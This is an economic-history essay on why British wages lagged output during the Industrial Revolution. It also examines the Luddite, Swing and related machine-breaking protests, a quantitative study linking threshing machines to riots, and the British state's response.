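The example assumes a fixed number of identical workers, all employed, who compete for jobs while employers compete for them. In the example, technology makes workers more effective and doesn't replace any of them. It also improves all at once, whereas Allen estimates that A grew by 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830. At that rate, a 50% rise takes about 31 years. The example also adds capital without requiring anyone to save for it, as somebody must in Allen's model.

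The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If it were 1, the same improvement in technology without new capital would raise the wage to 0.61 and leave labour's share at 50%. If it were 0.2, as in Allen's estimate for 1810, the wage would fall to 0.19 and labour's share to 16%. The average British wage did not fall anything like that far, partly because capital was growing throughout.

### Does the capital explanation fit?

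Allen's best evidence is the timing of investment. By his estimates, capital per worker grew by only 0.3 to 0.4% a year before 1830, then by about 1.1% a year from 1830 to 1860, when wages rose. Crafts's figures show the same pattern, about 0.4% a year from 1800 to 1830 and 1.6% from 1830 to 1860. Allen's model also reproduces the dates of the pause in wage growth, although he built it without data on income shares between 1770 and 1860.

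When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared. Extra workers spread the capital more thinly, just as a rise in A does. But after 1860 wages kept up with output even though the population grew about as fast as it had in the first half of the century, so population growth alone cannot have caused the lag.

The war with France may also have contributed to the shortage of capital. Williamson (1984), in *Why Was British Growth So Slow During the Industrial Revolution?*, argues that the government's enormous wartime borrowing held back private investment. Critics reply that the amount the government actually raised from lenders is inconsistent with this explanation. If Williamson is right, the war, a historical accident, helped cause the shortage that Allen attributes to technology.

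The evidence on profits is much weaker. Allen inferred the elasticity from the change in income shares between 1770 and 1860, taking labour's share to have fallen from 68% to 58%. Crafts estimates that it hardly changed, going from 61.0% to 60.2%. If Crafts is right, the low elasticity loses much of its support.

The profit rate is another problem, because it should have risen after 1800 if capital had become scarce. It did in Allen's data, but in Crafts's it was 15.3% in 1800 and 14.1% in 1830. Most of the increase came before 1800, when the new industries were still too small to have much effect on the national economy.

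The two sets of shares also imply different amounts of saving. With Allen's shares, his investment equation gives investment of 7.6% of national income in 1800 and 9.3% in 1840. With Crafts's shares, it gives 7.6% and 7.3%, so the shift in incomes would not have paid for any extra investment. This is only a rough check, because Allen estimated the equation from his own shares. Investment did rise, to about 11% of income in the 1830s and 1840s, but some of that was probably railway building that the model doesn't explain.

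Finally, the model has only one good, so it has no separate prices for bread and cloth. Its wage is closer to the product wage, which did not lag after 1800 according to Crafts's figures. Capital scarcity may well have slowed the growth of both output and pay, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why pay fell behind output.

### Automation, new tasks and bargaining power

Allen's model has a single average worker whom technology makes more effective, so it doesn't represent handloom weavers separately. Acemoglu and Johnson start from automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do. The wage an employer will pay depends on how much one more worker would add to output. In a mill where machines do nearly everything, output per worker can be very high even though another worker would add very little. So automation can raise average productivity and still reduce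 the demand for labour.

Workers can still gain from automation if the industry grows enough to need more people for the remaining tasks, or if other industries expand. Machine spinning had this effect, but the power loom did not, because spinning was already mechanised and clothing was a small part of household spending. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, new tasks that need people help workers most reliably. They think these tasks became important only with the railways in the 1830s and widespread only after about 1850.

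That timing fits the recovery of wages reasonably well. However, Crafts cites figures from Allen's later work showing that lower-middle-class families grew from 253,000 (8.6% of all families) in 1798 to 649,000 (15.4%) in 1846. New kinds of work were therefore spreading before 1850, though figures for only two years can't show whether most of the growth came before or after 1830.

The power loom arrived too late to explain most of the fall in weavers' pay. By 1820 weavers earned less than half of what they had in 1806, but all the power looms in Britain, even at 1823 speeds, could do the work of only about 25,000 of the 240,000 hand weavers. The trade had also grown by 56,000 weavers since 1806, which increased competition for work. The power loom is a much better explanation for why pay never recovered.

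Weavers were also too few to explain the whole lag in the national average wage. If a tenth of the workforce starts on average pay and then loses half of it, the average falls by 5%, about a third of a lag of perhaps 15%. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers. Automation explains who lost most better than it explains why everyone else gained so little.

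Acemoglu and Johnson add that technology is not enough to raise wages. Workers without votes or the right to bargain collectively may get little of the gain even when employers need them. They cite the cotton mills, where real pay rose little between about 1820 and 1850 despite large gains in productivity, though Allen is more positive about how men in the Lancashire mills fared. Weak bargaining power probably contributed, but competition among mill owners may have too, since it passed much of the gain to customers as cheaper cloth.

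The recovery weakens this argument, because a lack of political power did not stop wages from rising once other conditions changed. Average real wages rose by about 30% between 1830 and 1850, when most working men still could not vote and unions, though legal since 1824, were weak. On Crafts's figures, labour's share of income reached 65.3% in 1850, the highest share in his table.

Power may have affected how much workers gained, how long they worked for those gains and how badly the losers suffered, even if it did not determine when average wages began to rise. It also matters for working conditions, which a wage series does not measure.

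### What to expect from later technologies

If high food prices were the main cause, we shouldn't expect wages to lag every time a labour-saving technology arrives. Workers would gain or lose depending on the prices of the things they spend most on. They would do badly if the technology made goods they seldom buy cheaper while food or housing became scarcer. The product wage would then rise and the real wage would lag behind it.

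If Allen is right, wages are likely to lag when a technology needs much more capital than the economy has and employers can't easily manage with less. Profit rates should rise first, then investment, and finally wages. The lag would last longer if owners saved little of their profits, or if the technology kept improving faster than capital could grow. But more capital raises wages in his model because production still needs people. If machines could do whole jobs without people, building more of them would be like adding workers, and wages might never catch up.

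If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, wages might not recover. Pay would fall in the trades that machines take over, and average pay would stagnate until new tasks or growing industries created enough demand for labour. Workers who can bargain would gain more from the same machines than those who can't. But Britain's experience in the 1830s and 1840s suggests that pay can rise even where workers have few political rights, provided that employers need more workers.

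## Who protested, and what did they want?

British workers attacked machines on and off for more than 150 years. In 1675 the silk weavers of Spitalfields, in London, spent four days breaking and burning looms on which one man could do the work of nearly twenty. Farm workers were still breaking threshing machines in the 1830s. But most of the machine-breakers had other complaints as well, and some had nothing against the machines they broke. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* also points out that the main outbreaks came during the financial crises of 1811 and 1826 and the depressions of 1816 and 1830.

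| Episode | Main participants | Complaint about machines | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancashire, 1779 | Cotton workers | Large jennies and water frames | Poverty |
| East Midlands, 1811–12 | Stocking knitters | Wide frames used for cheap stockings | Pay rates, untrained labour, payment in goods |
| Yorkshire, 1812 | Cloth finishers | Shearing frames | Loss of legal protection |
| Lancashire and Cheshire, 1812 | Weavers, spinners, miners | Power looms | Food prices, pay, the government |
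| Peterloo, 1819 | Weavers and other reformers | None | The vote |
| East Lancashire, 1826 | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Unemployment |
| Swing, 1830–32 | Farm workers | Threshing machines | Wages, poor relief, tithes |
| Chartism, from 1838 | Workers in many trades | None in the Charter | The vote |
| Strikes of 1842 | Factory workers, miners | None | Wage cuts, the vote |

### The spinning riots

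When the first jennies appeared around Blackburn and Bolton in 1768–9, crowds burned them and pulled down the houses of weavers who kept them. The anger soon passed but returned in the late 1770s, when manufacturers introduced much larger machines. In 1779 a crowd attacked Arkwright's mill at Birkacre, in Lancashire. Two attackers were shot dead and another drowned, but the crowd came back and destroyed the mill. According to Cottontown's *Social Unrest* (1998), a local history, rioters also wrecked the Peel family's factory near Blackburn for the second time.

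Hobsbawm (1952) notes in *The machine breakers* that the rioters spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which fitted in a cottage, and destroyed the bigger ones, which suited only factories. Cotton spinners explained the difference to a parliamentary committee in 1780, saying that the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor" while the patent machines mostly belonged to the rich. Sparing the small jennies was partly self-interest, since a family with one earned more than a family with a spinning wheel. Still, the rioters owned some machines and wanted to keep them, so it is hard to call them enemies of machinery.

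Lancashire's cotton workers made no further serious attempts to keep out spinning machines after 1779, which Acemoglu and Johnson attribute to the weaving boom. Opposition may not have ended entirely, because Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004) reports documents showing that some Manchester Luddites later acted to defend the spinning trade.

### Stocking frames in the Midlands

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in organised campaigns, mainly between 1811 and 1816. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, an apprentice who had supposedly flattened his stocking frame with a hammer when his master told him to adjust it. The first were framework knitters in and around Nottingham, who made stockings for merchants called hosiers. Most knitters rented their frames by the week and owed the rent whether or not they had work.

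Trade was poor in 1811. Britain's economic war with Napoleon had led the United States to close its ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were bad. Hosiers were cutting piece rates, and some paid in goods instead of money. They were also hiring "colts", workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required.

The other complaint was about "cut-ups", stockings cut and sewn from flat sheets of cloth knitted on wider frames. A proper stocking came off the frame already shaped. Cut-ups took less skill to make, and the knitters thought they were so shoddy that they would ruin the trade's reputation. The knitters also believed that a charter from Charles II made cut-ups illegal and entitled them to destroy the frames that produced them.

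In early 1811 knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from the offending frames, which disabled them without lasting damage. They left the wires in churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers did not give way, and on 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold broke 50 or 60 frames. Two weeks later the hosiers recommended a return to the old rates, and the trade was fairly quiet over the summer. When the agreement failed in the autumn, the attacks resumed on a larger scale. According to Djangi's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (2025), the Luddites destroyed up to £10,000 worth of frames in the first year.

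Knitters had used stocking frames for about two hundred years, and had long used the wide kind for other goods without dispute. The *Nottingham Review* wrote in December 1811 that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the worthless goods made on them. The rival *Nottingham Journal* described the frames as new, and the Duke of Newcastle told the government that a new machine was letting hosiers employ women in place of men. Both papers had a point, since knitters had only recently begun making stockings on the old wide frames.

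The Luddites' choice of targets favours the *Review*'s account. At Bulwell in November, attackers forced their way into a hosier's house under gunfire, smashed his wide frames and left the ordinary ones alone. Elsewhere, Luddites broke ordinary frames too if the owner paid reduced rates or, in some cases, if women worked them. They were enforcing trade rules about price, quality and who could do the work, and the rules about who could do the work could hurt women who needed a job.

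They made the same demands in their letters. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) quotes a letter demanding that a hosier give out only work that was "full fashion full price and proper size", with a drawing of a gallows. The knitters also negotiated openly with employers and published lists of agreed prices. In spring 1812, after a new law made frame-breaking punishable by death, they gathered over 10,000 signatures within days for a petition to regulate the trade. The House of Lords rejected the resulting bill that July.

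### Shearing frames and power looms

In Yorkshire the machine itself was the main grievance. Croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface with hand shears that weighed 40 or 50 pounds. The shearing frame did the same job but required much less skill. The croppers had spent years asking Parliament to enforce old laws that protected their trade, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809.

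The attacks began around Huddersfield in February 1812. James Brook, a small master, had already dismantled his shearing frame out of fear, but the Luddites smashed it and left his hand shears undamaged. By early April they had cleared most of the small workshops of frames. The large mills were harder to attack. About 300 people wrecked one at Horbury, but when perhaps 150 attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, Cartwright and a guard of soldiers drove them off and fatally wounded two of them. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. After that they mostly raided houses for guns.

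Lancashire and Cheshire had the most mixed protests. The cotton weavers feared the power loom, but it was still rare, and low pay was an older and larger problem. The weavers had already tried petitions, and in 1808 they went on strike. They won a 20% rise but soon lost it.

In April 1812 a Manchester crowd wrecked the town's Exchange because the Prince Regent had kept the old government in office. Days later, spinners, miners and carters seized food in Macclesfield. The next day a crowd that grew to more than 3,000 attacked weaving factories in Stockport and destroyed the looms in one of them. Two men in women's clothes, calling themselves "General Ludd's wives", led groups around the district demanding food and money. At Middleton the defenders of a power-loom mill killed five attackers, and the crowd came back the following day with armed miners. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill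 at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

Some of the people who marched under Ludd's name in Lancashire wanted to destroy power looms, others wanted cheaper bread or a different government, and many probably wanted all three. It is therefore misleading to count them all as protesters against machinery.

### Bargaining, custom or privilege?

Hobsbawm called much of this "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters and weavers worked in scattered cottages and had no strike funds, so it was hard to stop everyone from working during a dispute. Breaking a frame cost the employer money and kept strike-breakers from using it. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained that the knitters were holding an ordinary strike against one firm because its workers mostly owned their frames and could withdraw them. He thought breaking frames was probably the most effective method against hosiers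 who rented them out.

Workers had destroyed equipment in disputes with employers long before the Industrial Revolution. In 1726–7 West Country weavers cut cloth from looms and broke tools in a dispute over pay, and got something like a collective contract. Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable pay rise, though they did not object to the machinery itself.

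This explanation fits the Midlands very well but Yorkshire less well. Croppers who smashed shearing frames wanted the frames gone, not a better rate for working them. Hobsbawm treats this hostility to the machines themselves as a separate kind of machine-breaking, and thinks it was surprisingly weak in Britain as a whole. Printers, for example, seem to have accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble, because the presses did not threaten their position.

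E. P. Thompson put more weight on what the workers believed they were owed. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) he set out to rescue the Luddite cropper and the "obsolete" handloom weaver from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He argued that Luddism came when Parliament was scrapping the old laws on wages and apprenticeship and imposing free markets on people who thought them unjust. The knitters' appeals to their charter and the croppers' long campaign to keep their laws support his argument. The knitters' leader, Gravener Henson, named followers of Adam Smith's free-market ideas, "Dr Smith's Disciples", as the opponents of the 1812 bill.

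Thompson's claim that Luddism was close to becoming an insurrection is more doubtful. The historian Malcolm Thomis saw almost no connection with revolutionary politics, while John Dinwiddy found that industrial and political protest became entangled in the later stages in Lancashire, Cheshire and Yorkshire, but not in the Midlands. Dinwiddy's view fits the regional evidence best. Reports of oaths and secret drilling need caution, since many came from paid spies. One group of spies told a Bolton magistrate that 823 weavers had been sworn in as Luddites and that about 250 were armed.

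Richard Jones, then a research student, makes a different objection in work publicised by the University of Cambridge (2012). He describes the Luddites as "elite craftspeople" defending a privileged position that most workers had never had. By his count, there were never more than a couple of thousand Luddites in a textile industry that employed a million people, and most attacks involved four to ten people. He argues that unskilled workers had long been losing jobs to machines and had little reason to join in.

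Jones studied mainly Yorkshire, and "elite" fairly describes the croppers. It suits the Nottingham knitters much less, since they rented their tools and struggled to pay for food. His count also depends on who qualifies as a Luddite, because the crowd at Middleton alone was said to number 3,000.

Active Luddites were probably few, but they had many supporters. Hobsbawm says that nobody in Nottinghamshire informed on any of them, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. Neither of the men who died at Rawfolds was a cropper. Only two of those killed in the fighting with troops after the Middleton attack were cotton workers. The others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. Such people would not have joined the fighting if the movement had mattered only to privileged craftsmen.

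### From machines to the vote

The weavers' complaints peaked again in 1818–19. By then Parliament had repeatedly refused to help them, and more of them had concluded that Parliament itself had to be reformed. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand reform of political representation. They made no demand about power looms. The authorities broke up the meeting by force, and journalists and reformers called the event Peterloo, in mockery of the victory at Waterloo.

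Artisans had already campaigned for reform in the 1790s, inspired by the French Revolution and Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man*, but the government suppressed them. After 1815 the movement grew, spreading from a few towns into small industrial villages.

Factory workers had their own complaints. During a Manchester strike in 1818, a cotton spinner published an address to the public that described work from five in the morning until eight or nine at night, with three-quarters of an hour for dinner. He mostly blamed employers for keeping wages low, though he also called steam engines "terrible machines".

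Workers kept breaking machines after they had taken up politics. In April 1826, during a severe slump, handloom weavers spent three days destroying about 1,000 power looms around Blackburn, Accrington and other Lancashire towns. This was more clearly an attack on machines than the riots of 1812 were, and the weavers had better reason for it because the number of power looms was now growing fast. They destroyed at most about 7% of the country's power looms, based on the 1820 count. Some employers shared the weavers' fears. Merchants and woollen manufacturers in nearby Rossendale had passed resolutions against power looms some years earlier.

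In 1816, farm workers in East Anglia attacked threshing machines and asked for cheaper flour and two shillings a day. Some marched behind a banner reading "Bread or Blood". Farm workers there attacked machines again in 1822. The much larger Swing riots, a wave of arson, threats and threshing-machine breaking, began in east Kent in August 1830. The first gang, about two dozen labourers, craftsmen and small farmers, warned local farmers to stop using the machines and then broke the machines of those who refused. As the riots spread, people also demanded higher wages, lower tithes (payments to the church) and sometimes parliamentary reform. One of the Kent men reportedly said they would deal with the parsons the next year and the statesmen the year after.

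The Reform Act of 1832 left most working men without a vote. Chartism, the mass movement that followed, took its name from the People's Charter of 1838, which contained six demands: votes for all adult men, secret ballots, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for MPs and no property requirement for MPs. None of the demands concerned machinery or workers' wages. But many Chartists came from the trades that machines were ruining, and Thompson says that home-based workers in the north and Midlands were as prominent in the movement as factory hands.

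Workers made both kinds of demand together in the summer of 1842, when wage cuts set off strikes across the industrial north. Strikers went from mill to mill pulling the plugs out of the boilers, which stopped the steam engines without wrecking them. Cottontown's *Cotton riots 1878* names political radicalism as a major cause of these "plug riots". Many of the strikes began over wages, but strike meetings then voted to stay out until the Charter became law. These workers earned their living from machines and wanted better pay for running them.

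The demands shifted towards political rights partly because the workforce had changed. A handloom weaver in 1826 might hope to get rid of the power loom, but a power-loom weaver in 1842 had no reason to.

### The worst hit and the best organised

The workers hit hardest were not always the ones who protested most. Hand spinning had employed far more people than any trade the Luddites defended, yet the women who lost that work formed no comparable protest movement, even in villages where no weaving boom made up for the loss. They had worked at home, often for only part of the year, and had no trade society to organise them. Griffin also notes that machine-breaking was almost entirely male. Some of the women's complaints may have gone unrecorded, since newspapers and officials were much more likely to report a riot than grumbling.

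The croppers, at the other extreme, had one of the strongest craft unions outside London and took up arms while many still had a trade to defend. History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* describes their campaign as less organised than those in the Midlands and Lancashire, perhaps because it developed so quickly. But a strong union could still help because the men already knew and trusted one another. Hobsbawm thinks croppers resisted for so long because they kept much of their control over hiring even after some of the work was mechanised.

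However, workers could protest without formal organisation. Farm labourers had almost no unions, yet they carried out the largest wave of machine-breaking. They lived near one another, and the threshing machine threatened their winter wages. Handloom weavers, who were badly hit and able to organise, protested for thirty years in nearly every way open to them.

Hobsbawm observes that employers usually brought in machines when trade was good and displaced workers could find other work. By the time a slump came, employers had trained new people to run the machines, and the old hand workers could no longer stop production by refusing to work.

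## Did machines cause riots, and did riots slow machines?

The Swing riots are a good test of whether labour-saving machines cause unrest, because only some English villages had threshing machines by 1830. Historians have also blamed the riots on a poor harvest, news of revolutions in France and Belgium, enclosure, Irish migrants and discontent with poor relief. Joel Mokyr and two co-authors argued in 2015 that others had greatly exaggerated the labourers' fear of machines. Caprettini and Voth disagreed, and used data from 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to test whether the machines caused unrest.

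### Counting machines and riots

Nobody at the time counted threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched the advertisements in 60 regional newspapers from January 1800 to July 1830. Notices of farms for sale or to let listed the machinery that came with the farm. They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, and added the machines described in county surveys for the Board of Agriculture. For riots, they used a historical society's list of about 3,000 incidents that took place between August 1830 and December 1832, compiled from court records and newspapers.

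The chance of at least one riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one or more.

The machines also seem to have put men out of work in winter. In an appendix to the 2019 version of their paper, Caprettini and Voth estimate that the gap between winter and summer unemployment was about two percentage points wider for each recorded machine. Summer unemployment was no higher where there were machines, which makes sense because threshing was winter work. The published article gives winter unemployment as 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, but these figures are probably mislabeled increases from summer to winter. The article's summary table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8% and the average increase at 5.5 points.

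Parishes with machines may have differed from others in ways that also caused riots. To account for this, Caprettini and Voth used regression to compare parishes that were similar in population density, share of farm workers, ratio of men to women, and distance from both a newspaper town and Elham, the Kent village where the riots began. In this ordinary regression, each recorded machine was associated with 0.39 more riots, or 0.35 after also allowing for regional differences. The average parish had 0.31 riots, so one machine was associated with more than a doubling of the expected number.

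Only about a quarter of those extra riots were attacks on threshing machines, and the rest were fires, threatening letters and other protests. Caprettini and Voth conclude that the machines set off unrest of every kind. The pattern could also mean that villages with machines had other grievances that the regression did not control for.

Machines alone weren't enough to cause a riot. Nearly three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riots, and the regression's variables together explain only about 6% of the variation between parishes. In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire, saying that somebody will always throw a match, so the question is why the forest was dry.

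### What clay soil can show

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would make machines seem to cause less unrest than they did. The record of machines, which relies on advertisements, is also incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

To get around these problems, Caprettini and Voth used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many machines a parish had but has no other connection with riots. If riots vary with it, the machines must be the reason.

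They chose heavy clay soil. In Britain such soil tended to hold water and was hard to work, so farmers preferred to grow wheat on lighter land. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. A farmer on clay therefore had less reason to buy a machine, whatever the local labourers thought of it.

Suppose we compare 100 parishes that have no heavy soil with 100 that have nothing else, and the two groups are otherwise alike. On Caprettini and Voth's figures:

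- The parishes without clay had about 3.4 more recorded machines.
- They also had about 21.8 more riots.
- If the machines caused all the extra riots, each caused 21.8 ÷ 3.4 = about 6.4.

Allowing for differences between regions gives 6.6.

The calculation fails if clay affected riots in some other way. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with and without clay were similar in population density, occupations, spending on poor relief and the share of land under cereals. Soil also did not predict unrest before 1830, but they found only 679 incidents from 1758 to 1829, which weakens that check. They did not compare farm sizes or wages, and wheat farms may have differed in both.

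The link between clay and wheat also looks weak. Going from no clay to all clay halved the number of recorded machines but lowered the ratio of wheat to oats sold at the nearest market by only about 5 to 7%. However, sales in a market town are a rough measure of what one parish grew.

Caprettini and Voth calculate that their result would lose statistical significance only if effects of soil unrelated to machines explained about three-quarters of the connection between soil and riots. A smaller share would still shrink the estimate. If it were half, for example, the estimate would fall from 6.4 to 3.2.

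Caprettini and Voth's earlier work strengthens the case that machines caused riots because it used different instruments. In 2018 they reported that, within regions with similar farming, riots were more common where there was more running water to drive a machine. Running water might have affected riots in other ways too, but probably not in the same ways as soil.

### Why the two estimates differ so much

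The soil-based estimate is 16 to 19 times the ordinary one. Caprettini and Voth attribute the difference mainly to the two problems above, farmers' caution and the missing machines, which both lower the ordinary estimate.

The missing machines also push the larger estimate up. If the records included only one machine in nine everywhere, as they did in the parishes where rioters attacked machines, the 3.4 extra machines in the example would represent about 30 real ones, and 21.8 riots would come to roughly 0.7 per machine. The ordinary estimate would also rise, to about 0.65, because more than 40% of the parishes with no recorded machine would actually have had one. This rough arithmetic assumes that no parish had more than one machine, but it suggests that undercounting could explain most of the difference between the two estimates.

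Even so, the larger estimate is hard to accept in full. The data contain about 600 recorded machines and 2,980 riots. At 6.4 riots each, the machines would have caused about 3,800 riots, more than took place. Correcting for missing machines doesn't change that total, since it raises the number of machines in the same proportion as it lowers the riots per machine. Perhaps the machines that farmers bought because of their soil caused more riots than most. Chance could also explain the excess, since the 95% range runs from about 1 to 12 riots per machine after allowing for similarities between neighbouring parishes.

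There is good evidence that threshing machines helped cause the riots, since the ordinary comparison and both sets of instruments show an effect in the same direction. But the 6.4 figure does not mean that a typical machine caused 6.4 riots.

### Other work nearby

Farmers in northern England and southern Scotland were the first to adopt the threshing machine. According to Collins's *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, it was standard on most large grain farms there by 1815. Yet the riots were concentrated in southern counties such as Kent, Wiltshire and Hampshire, and in Norfolk. Many northern labourers lived near growing industrial towns, which may have made the loss of threshing work easier to bear.

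Caprettini and Voth tested this idea by splitting the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres, including Manchester, Leeds, Birmingham and London. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the nearer half as in the farther half. They also compared parishes by how much common land had been enclosed, because labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on the commons and lost that income when landowners fenced off the land. The table gives the ordinary estimates from the 2019 version. The lower figure in each pair allows for regional differences, except in the second row, where the higher figure does.

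| Parishes | Extra riots per recorded machine |
|---|---|
| All | 0.35–0.39 |
| Nearer to manufacturing | 0.17–0.18 |
| Further from manufacturing | 0.46–0.54 |
| Less common land enclosed | 0.16–0.22 |
| More common land enclosed | 0.56–0.62 |

Caprettini and Voth explain the pattern with the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice". People could leave (exit) if they had another job to go to, and protested (voice) if they didn't.

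Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive. Within half the sample, soil predicts machines too weakly to serve as an instrument, so the comparisons rest on ordinary correlations. They also have no data on who moved, so they use distance from a town as a proxy for the chance of finding work. But parishes near towns may have differed in other ways, such as paying higher farm wages. In 2018 they also reported that machines and riots were less closely linked where poor relief was more generous, but that finding does not appear in the published article.

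Threshing was an unusually harsh case of displacement. Labourers depended on threshing for winter work. The new machines created no skilled jobs in its place, because farmers ran them with horses, women and boys. Caprettini and Voth contrast this with the gradual loss of jobs such as telephone operator, which affected a small part of the workforce. They accept that unrest over technological unemployment has been rare.

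### Did farmers give up the machines?

If farmers held back because they feared riots, then protest was already slowing adoption of the machine before 1830. Caprettini and Voth made a stronger claim in the abstract of a 2017 working paper, stating that in areas affected by the riots "technology adoption and patenting rates slowed down for decades thereafter". In their 2018 summary, they added that farmers in those areas had avoided other new machines too. They also found that patenting was higher in parishes further from the riots, a pattern that did not exist before 1830.

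Caprettini and Voth had dropped this claim from the paper's abstract by December 2019, and it does not appear in the published article. They give no reason. They may have cut it to save space, since the article is only 16 pages long, but an unpublished result still deserves less weight. The patent evidence also has an obvious weakness, because patenting might have shifted away from the riot areas even without the riots. The riots were mainly in the rural south, while industry was expanding in the north.

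Other historians think the riots delayed the threshing machine. Hobsbawm writes that labourers probably destroyed most of the machines in the affected areas. The labourers soon lost the wage rises they had won, but the machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He suggests that these poorly organised farm workers may have been the most effective machine-breakers.

According to Collins, many farmers put their threshing machines away after the riots, either to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to. The machines spread faster again after 1835, but some employers were still cautious in the 1860s. Many farmers at first used them only for wheat and kept the flail for other grain, so that they would not displace too many people at once. Some tried hand-powered threshing machines in the 1840s, possibly for the same reason. Caprettini and Voth found little evidence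 on hand-powered machines, but what they found suggests that these saved almost no labour.

Northumberland had threshing machines long before the riots. *The Threshing Machine*, a study of the county, cites a description of the machines as "general" in the north of the county by 1797. Steam-powered ones were at first confined to the northern coast but had spread further inland and to the south-east by 1831–50. So some farmers were installing steam threshers in the same decades that others were going back to the flail. This fits the idea that the riots delayed the machines, but Northumberland also differed from the south in many other ways.

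Cheap labour is the main alternative explanation. Even before 1830, some parishes paid farmers to keep threshing by hand. One Northamptonshire farmer said he hardly ever used a machine because his parish had always been short of work. A farmer who replaced his labourers might have to help support them through local taxes, so the machine saved him less than it appeared to. Farms needed more workers after 1835, and from 1850 labour became scarcer because so many people were leaving the countryside. Machines would probably have spread faster in those years even without the earlier riots.

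Some farmers had never much wanted the machines either. A magistrates' clerk at Hindon, in Wiltshire, reported in 1830 that where the crowds had not destroyed the machines, farmers had put them out to be destroyed. Hobsbawm says we cannot tell how much of the delay in adopting machines was due to the labourers and how much to employers who also disliked them.

The riots delayed the spread of threshing machines by at least five years in many places, and by longer for farmers who kept using the flail for part of their crop. Nobody has measured the delay precisely, because the surviving records are too sparse to trace the machines' spread year by year. But by the 1880s farmers threshed almost all of Britain's grain by machine.

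### Cloth-finishing machines and power looms

The shearmen of Wiltshire, who finished woollen cloth as the Yorkshire croppers did, may have won a longer delay. In 1802 they spent three months attacking clothiers who used the new finishing machines. Hobsbawm reports that they wrecked mills, burned hayricks, barns and kennels, cut down trees and destroyed loads of cloth. The authorities could not find the main culprits, partly because many small masters sided with the shearmen.

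Hobsbawm thinks that this campaign "certainly postponed the spread of mechanization". His evidence is an 1816 petition whose signers complained that Trowbridge had no gig mills (machines that raised the surface of the cloth for shearing) or shearing frames during the war, but that they were now "Increasing Every Day". If that is right, the shearmen kept the machines out of the town for roughly a dozen years. However, the signers wanted help from Parliament, so they had a reason to exaggerate how suddenly the machines had arrived.

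The Yorkshire Luddites of 1812 had more success against small workshops than against large mills such as Rawfolds. A small master with one or two frames could lose them all in a night, while a mill owner could pay for guards. The attacks may therefore have delayed mechanisation in the workshops more than in the mills, and so helped the larger firms.

Employers sometimes encouraged resistance for that reason. In 1834 the factory investigator E. C. Tufnell accused many cotton masters of urging workers to strike against the first manufacturers to install larger mules. Hobsbawm also quotes a historian of French machine-breaking who found that some incidents had more to do with competition between backward and advanced manufacturers than with workers' anger. In such cases, the workers' protest only partly explains any delay.

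Riots did not visibly slow the spread of cotton machinery nationally. Mule spinning spread rapidly in the decade after the Lancashire riots of 1779, and the number of power looms kept rising fast after the handloom weavers' attacks of 1826. The national totals can't rule out a delay in particular towns.

Competition helps explain why attacks worked better against threshing machines than against power looms. If a cotton town kept out the power loom, its weavers still had to compete with cheaper cloth from other towns. The threshing machine made less difference to a farmer's costs, particularly where labour was cheap, so he could go back to the flail without losing his market. Other Wiltshire clothiers and the Yorkshire mills could also undersell Trowbridge, so a local ban on shearing frames would have become harder to maintain as the machines spread.

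Even a temporary delay could matter a great deal to the workers who won it. A shearman who was 45 in 1802 would have been nearly 60 by the time of the Trowbridge petition, with most of his working life behind him.

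## How did the British state respond?

Parliament did not ban any of the machines that workers were breaking. It punished rioters, usually within months, and repealed old laws on wages and apprenticeship that might have protected workers. It left the poorest to parish relief, which it made harsher in 1834. It also passed reforms on unions, voting, factory hours and grain, but most of these came decades after the first workers had lost their livelihoods.

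### Soldiers and hangings

Since 1788 the penalty for breaking a stocking frame had been transportation, or exile to a penal colony. The Frame Breaking Act of March 1812 raised it to death. The Act also required anyone who had somebody else's frame at home, as most knitters did, to report damage to the owner within 24 hours and testify before a magistrate within 48, or risk prison.

Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that critics doubted the death penalty would work. They argued that witnesses had been unwilling to come forward when the punishment was transportation, and were unlikely to be more willing when a neighbour could be hanged. In December 1813 Parliament went back to transportation, with a minimum sentence of seven years. After Luddites wrecked a lace factory at Loughborough in 1816, Parliament restored the death penalty until August 1820.

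The government also sent in the army. Hobsbawm puts the force used against the Luddites at 12,000 men, more than Wellington took to fight the French in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In July 1812 about 1,000 of them were in Huddersfield. That month Parliament gave magistrates wider powers to search for weapons.

The new Frame Breaking Act had little to do with the largest group of Luddite executions. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men and transported others, as The National Archives recounts in *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. Three of the 17 had been convicted of murdering the mill owner William Horsfall, and five over the attack on Rawfolds mill. Most of the rest had stolen weapons or money. These were already capital crimes, and the Act covered stocking and lace frames, not the shearing frames that the Yorkshire men had attacked.

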